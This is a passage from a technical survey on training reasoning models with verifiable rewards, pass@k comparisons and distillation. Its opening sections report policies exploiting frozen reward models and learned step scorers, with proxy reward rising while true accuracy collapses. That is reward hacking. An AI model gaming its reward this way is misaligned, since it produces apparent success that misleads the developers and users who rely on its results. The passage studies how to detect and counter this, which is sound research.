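A developer can also collect new labels on the policy's current answers and refit the verifier. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run of total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. They did not test this formula, and it must fail once the stages become very short.

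Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this directly using GRPO on a task where running the output shows whether it is right. With a frozen reward model, the learned reward rose while the true reward fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the reward model on true results for a 10% sample, the true reward was six times as high as with the frozen model. Refitting on a language model's verdicts with the same budget worked less well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports that a correction based on audits reversed a fall in correctness.

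This requires a steady supply of reliable labels. In Reddy and Karmakar's artificial tasks, 150 labels on the answers that the verifier ranked highest helped more than 1,500 on random answers. They found no such advantage on real code, where the verifier was so weak that its top-ranked answers were uninformative.

Occasional checks may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which switching to a perfect verifier every tenth update prevented a plateau but not a collapse. Preventing the collapse required switching every second update. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one used for training. Using it for half of all updates would make judging more than ten times as expensive.

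### Scoring steps as well as answers

A check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Scoring the steps can distinguish the two, and works best where a rule can do the scoring. In the text-to-SQL project, ignoring the supplied background facts caused 8 of 33 failures before the researchers penalised this and 1 of 23 afterwards, a large drop, although the counts are small. The improvement required rules written for this one task, and longer reasoning that had to address each fact twice.

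Learned scores for individual steps are riskier because they give the policy more places to find a scoring error. Gupta and Joshi report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school mathematics after training against a learned step scorer. In another study, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. Good step labels are also hard to get. Errors affect about 20% of those in PRM800K, a widely used dataset.

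One training setup avoided this kind of exploitation by taking the reward from the answer check and using the step scorer only on problems where every attempt had failed. Those problems would otherwise have given GRPO no learning signal, and limiting the scorer to them left the policy few chances to exploit it.

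## When imitation matches or beats reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning only works if the model succeeds at least sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 16,000 groups of 64 attempts contains a success. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from the other groups, whereas a single demonstration shows it a correct solution, however unlikely it was to write that solution itself.

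The gradients show the same limit. If a problem has only one correct trace, which the model writes with probability p, cloning follows the gradient of log p and reinforcement learning on average follows the gradient of p. The first is 1/p times as large as the second. When p is one in a million, the average reinforcement learning update is therefore a million times smaller than the cloning update.

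### How much one attempt teaches

A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, and much less when successes are rare. On average, it carries 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1% and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. The information in a demonstration grows with its length. If the model typically gives the demonstrator's next token a probability of 0.9, each token carries 0.15 bits, and a 1,000-token solution carries about 150. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, likewise describes reinforcement learning as providing a fixed number of bits per attempt, and imitation of a teacher as providing a number proportional to length.

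This comparison overstates the advantage of demonstrations, because many of their bits concern wording. The practical difference can still be large. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found that, for models that read both text and images, cloning 2,000 solutions worked at least as well as reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems from the same source. The solutions came from models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, though, so the models trained on them also benefited from their teachers' abilities.

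### Base models that catch up

If reinforcement learning depends on occasional successes, it may only make them more frequent, without enabling the model to solve new problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, the fraction of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

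Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

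In mathematics, a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It had little or no advantage on three easier or less similar benchmarks.

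Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce them. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning reaches it 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.41, so sound attempts get an average weight of +0.49 and unsound ones −0.21. The theorem applies to training problems that the model already solves in some attempts, so it cannot show that training makes new problems solvable.

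Lucky guesses explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. Guessing is also unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) suggests that some sound reasoning was already available before reinforcement learning. It gave a model with an optional thinking mode 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems and required sound reasoning as well as a right answer. In one check, the model solved 10% of the problems before reinforcement learning with thinking off, and 50% with thinking on. After reinforcement learning, it solved 52% with thinking off and 60% with thinking on. Turning thinking on therefore helped about as much as reinforcement learning with thinking off. With thinking on, reinforcement learning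 added 10 points, or five problems, with a confidence interval of 0 to 20 points.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that many published crossovers were statistically weak. Yang tested nine public models at their usual token limits. Only one showed both a gain at small k and a loss at large k, and that result was narrow and did not survive a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four fell behind their base models at large k, but in three cases the loss could have been due to chance. These tests had limited power, and Yang estimated that one of them would have detected a real loss of the observed size only about a fifth of the time.

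The token limit can also create or hide a crossover, because base models run out of tokens more often. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model left 31% of its answers unfinished, while its trained version left 12% unfinished. Yang therefore raised the limit to 32,000 and tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the first model's training set. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

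| Trained model (parameters) | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion) | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL (1.5 billion) | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason (7 billion) | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models show statistically reliable losses, but neither larger model does. This makes it hard to accept the claim in the full title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) that every gain at pass@1 brings a loss at pass@k, unless AceReason's loss appears only beyond 128 attempts.

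A small net loss can hide larger gains and losses. DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its base model never solved in 128 attempts, and lost 33 that the base model had solved at least once. Problems that were equally hard for the base model could have opposite outcomes after training. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, and ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, more than half of the trained models' attempts ended in the same wrong answer. Yang also gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine such problems, and it finished only 17% of its attempts correctly.

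*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports similar gains and losses. Some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable as training continued. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting the problems that the base model rarely solves, and attributes most of its method's advantage to losing fewer of them.

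The early experiments may have stopped too soon. ProRL was trained for longer and on a wider range of tasks than most models, and its developers argued in 2025 that such training expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged losses at large k, where k is the number of attempts per problem. In Yang's test on competition mathematics, ProRL had the largest gain with one attempt but still fell behind with 128, so longer training did not prevent the loss. The test did not cover the other kinds of task in ProRL's training.

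Whether a model has gained a new ability also depends on whether we define an ability as solving the whole problem or as taking each step. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.3, it succeeds about three times in 100 billion attempts. Increasing the probability for each step to 0.95 raises the chance of a full solution to 36%. In practice, no experiment could find such a solution by sampling the base model, although that model could already take every step.

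### Buried moves in chess

Chess lets researchers examine individual steps, because a program can check each move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They next used cloning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before moving, then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

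Reinforcement learning steadily improved accuracy on one attempt. It barely changed pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, except in the smallest model tested this way. More pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the cloned model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it brought some unlikely correct moves into the model's top three choices, but also made wrong moves more likely.

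Shen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing preferences. But they count a move as unlikely if its probability is below 5%, and a move just under that threshold still has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can promote moves the model seldom chooses, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can find moves the model would never have tried.

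### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek first ran GRPO directly on a large base model, without any demonstrations of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, did very well on AIME 2024, and its reasoning traces grew longer during training. It is the best-known evidence that cloned reasoning traces are not essential. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning.

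The same approach worked poorly on a base model with 32 billion parameters, whereas cloning R1's traces worked well. Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's reasoning was less sound to begin with, so right answers were a less reliable sign of good reasoning. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after cloning R1's answers to 800,000 prompts. Wen and colleagues reached about 44% on the same test when they ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with the DAPO recipe, whose developers had reported just over 50%.

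This comparison favours imitation as a way to train small models, but it does not show that imitation could have produced R1, because the small models copied reasoning that reinforcement learning had already improved in a much larger model.

### Accuracy and capability

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's accuracy (the chance that one attempt succeeds) from its capability (whether it can produce a right answer at all). They count a problem as beyond a model's capability if 256 attempts all fail, though the model's true success rate on that problem could still be as high as 1.2%.

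Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem. Of the test problems that the base model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, 83% were solved more than 128 times after training. Of those it had solved one to four times, 17% were not solved at all after training. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, so such a problem rarely affects training. Updates from easier problems can also make its rare correct solutions less likely.

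Kim and colleagues then tried to reproduce the benefit by cloning. Cloning the base model's own correct answers raised its accuracy on the training problems from 64.0% to 74.7%, but on the test problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Cloning correct answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning raised test accuracy to 74.2%, close to that model's own 74.8%. Hou, Zhang and colleagues also found that cloning passed on nearly all of the improvement. Kim and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning had produced better solutions than the base model could write. This evidence is indirect, because the base model may have written similar solutions too rarely for them to stand out among its other correct answers.

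Copying a stronger teacher can also increase capability. Kim and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled model, reportedly trained on 800,000 answers from R1, with a model they trained only on a teacher's answers to problems the base model could already solve. Both became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's showed a clear gain in capability. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to new knowledge in the teacher's answers, but the amount of training data also differed greatly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge.

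Yang's controlled experiment supports the same conclusion with a much smaller dataset. Yang trained four versions of a similar base model with GRPO on 8,000 problems, and a fifth by cloning reference solutions to 1,405 of them. With one attempt at each of 3,000 new problems, a GRPO model gained 23 points over the base model, and the cloned model gained 12. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the cloned model solved 24 more. Of these differences at 4,096 attempts, only the cloned model's is statistically reliable. GRPO is therefore the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but cloning is better for a user who can check thousands of answers.

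### When the student writes and the teacher grades

On-policy distillation trains on the student's own traces, as reinforcement learning does, but a stronger teacher model scores every token, so the feedback is as dense as in cloning. The score for the token yₜ is

log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is −3.4. If both give it the same probability, the score is zero. The sum of the scores over a trace, averaged over the student's traces, equals −KL(student ‖ teacher), so raising the scores brings the student closer to the teacher on text that the student generates. Scoring a trace takes one forward pass through the teacher, which uses much less compute than generating a trace.

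In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that started this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

The table shows results the company quotes from the Qwen3 technical report. Both later methods started from a student model that had already cloned teacher traces. GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

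| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning teacher traces | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 400,000 traces, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% through further cloning would have taken 9 times as much computation with ready-made traces, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. These figures exclude the computation used to train the teacher.

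In another experiment, the company trained the 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Both runs used on-policy data, so that cannot explain the difference. Most of it probably comes from the teacher's token scores, although distillation also worked with shorter traces and smaller batches. The company interprets reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies, which takes longer than copying a strategy that a teacher has already found.

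On-policy data is not enough without feedback. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate its own unfiltered answers to chat prompts, and the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The expected update is zero at first, as in the analysis of linear SPIN. But each finite batch moves the model slightly away from its starting point, and the fixed data then no longer match its outputs.

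On-policy data may still help a student learn from a teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues found that cloning worked as well as on-policy distillation when the student could represent its teacher. The Qwen3 student was much smaller than the largest models in its family, so it may have gained more from corrections to its own text. Together, these experiments suggest that a model finds a better strategy by training on the reward, and that on-policy data sometimes makes that strategy easier to teach to a student.

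The method needs a good teacher, and a student that already writes some of what the teacher would write. Using the model as its own teacher, with the solution added to its prompt, does not reliably solve the problem of finding a good teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach made five Qwen3 and OLMo models worse on long reasoning traces.

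### How much ability comes from imitation

Pretraining uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, with the writers of the training text as demonstrators. This is the basis for one argument that most of a language model's ability still comes from imitation, even when reinforcement learning makes it much better at reasoning. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer of 20 tokens. The probability of producing it by choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have to double 312 times to reach 1. If pretraining raises the probability to one in 1,000, it accounts for 302 of those doublings. If reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, that adds fewer than 10.

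Supporters also point out that reasoning traces are still mostly readable. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct does not require ordinary language, so the traces might have drifted further from it if rewards had shaped most of the model's reasoning. Some drift does occur, as when R1-Zero mixes languages.

Critics reply that doublings are a poor measure of value, because a model that is right 90% of the time is useful to most people and one that is right once in 1,000 attempts isn't. Readable traces are also weak evidence, because a model's internal computation can change while its language stays the same. And in some domains, reward alone can build a great deal of knowledge. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human examples. Shen and colleagues consider this approach impractical for language models at present, because there are far more possible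 texts than moves and a model that wrote at random would almost never earn a reward.

Their chess experiments tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These were small models, so the percentages may not apply to large language models.

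Imitation and reinforcement learning are also becoming harder to separate. The 400,000 traces in the distillation experiment came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning may have produced much of what the student learned by imitation.

### Imitation first, then reward

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and cloning can provide them, so cloning usually comes first. Chu, Zhai and colleagues found this necessary in their card game, where the base model's answers were too disorganised to grade. Yu and colleagues tested the order on four models of different strength. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four benchmarks of maths problems with images.

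| Model (parameters) | Before | Cloning | GRPO | Cloning, then GRPO | DAPO | Cloning, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2 billion) | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

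Cloning beat GRPO on the three weaker models and lost to it on the strongest. Adding reinforcement learning after cloning improved every model by 1.6 to 5.0 points. Cloning before reinforcement learning helped the weaker models most. With DAPO, the benefit fell from 7.0 points for the weakest model to zero for the strongest, which presumably already solved enough problems to learn from. The combined runs had more total training than either method alone, which may explain some of their advantage.

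The type of demonstration also matters. In the chess experiments, cloning only the correct moves improved accuracy on one attempt, but in larger models it added less and less to pass@16. Adding written-out continuations to the cloning data gave a higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles. Shen and colleagues started reinforcement learning from these models because they produced a wider range of correct solutions to reinforce.

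A short period of cloning cannot replace missing pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that teaching basic retrieval and reasoning skills after pretraining took about as long as pretraining itself. In its 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest kind of two-step reasoning without written steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens. The paper recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining from early on. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher accuracy for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more text improved faster. Both patterns held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

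Cloning can also undo some of what a model learned in earlier training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on a mixture of company documents and chat, the assistant's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original assistant as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.
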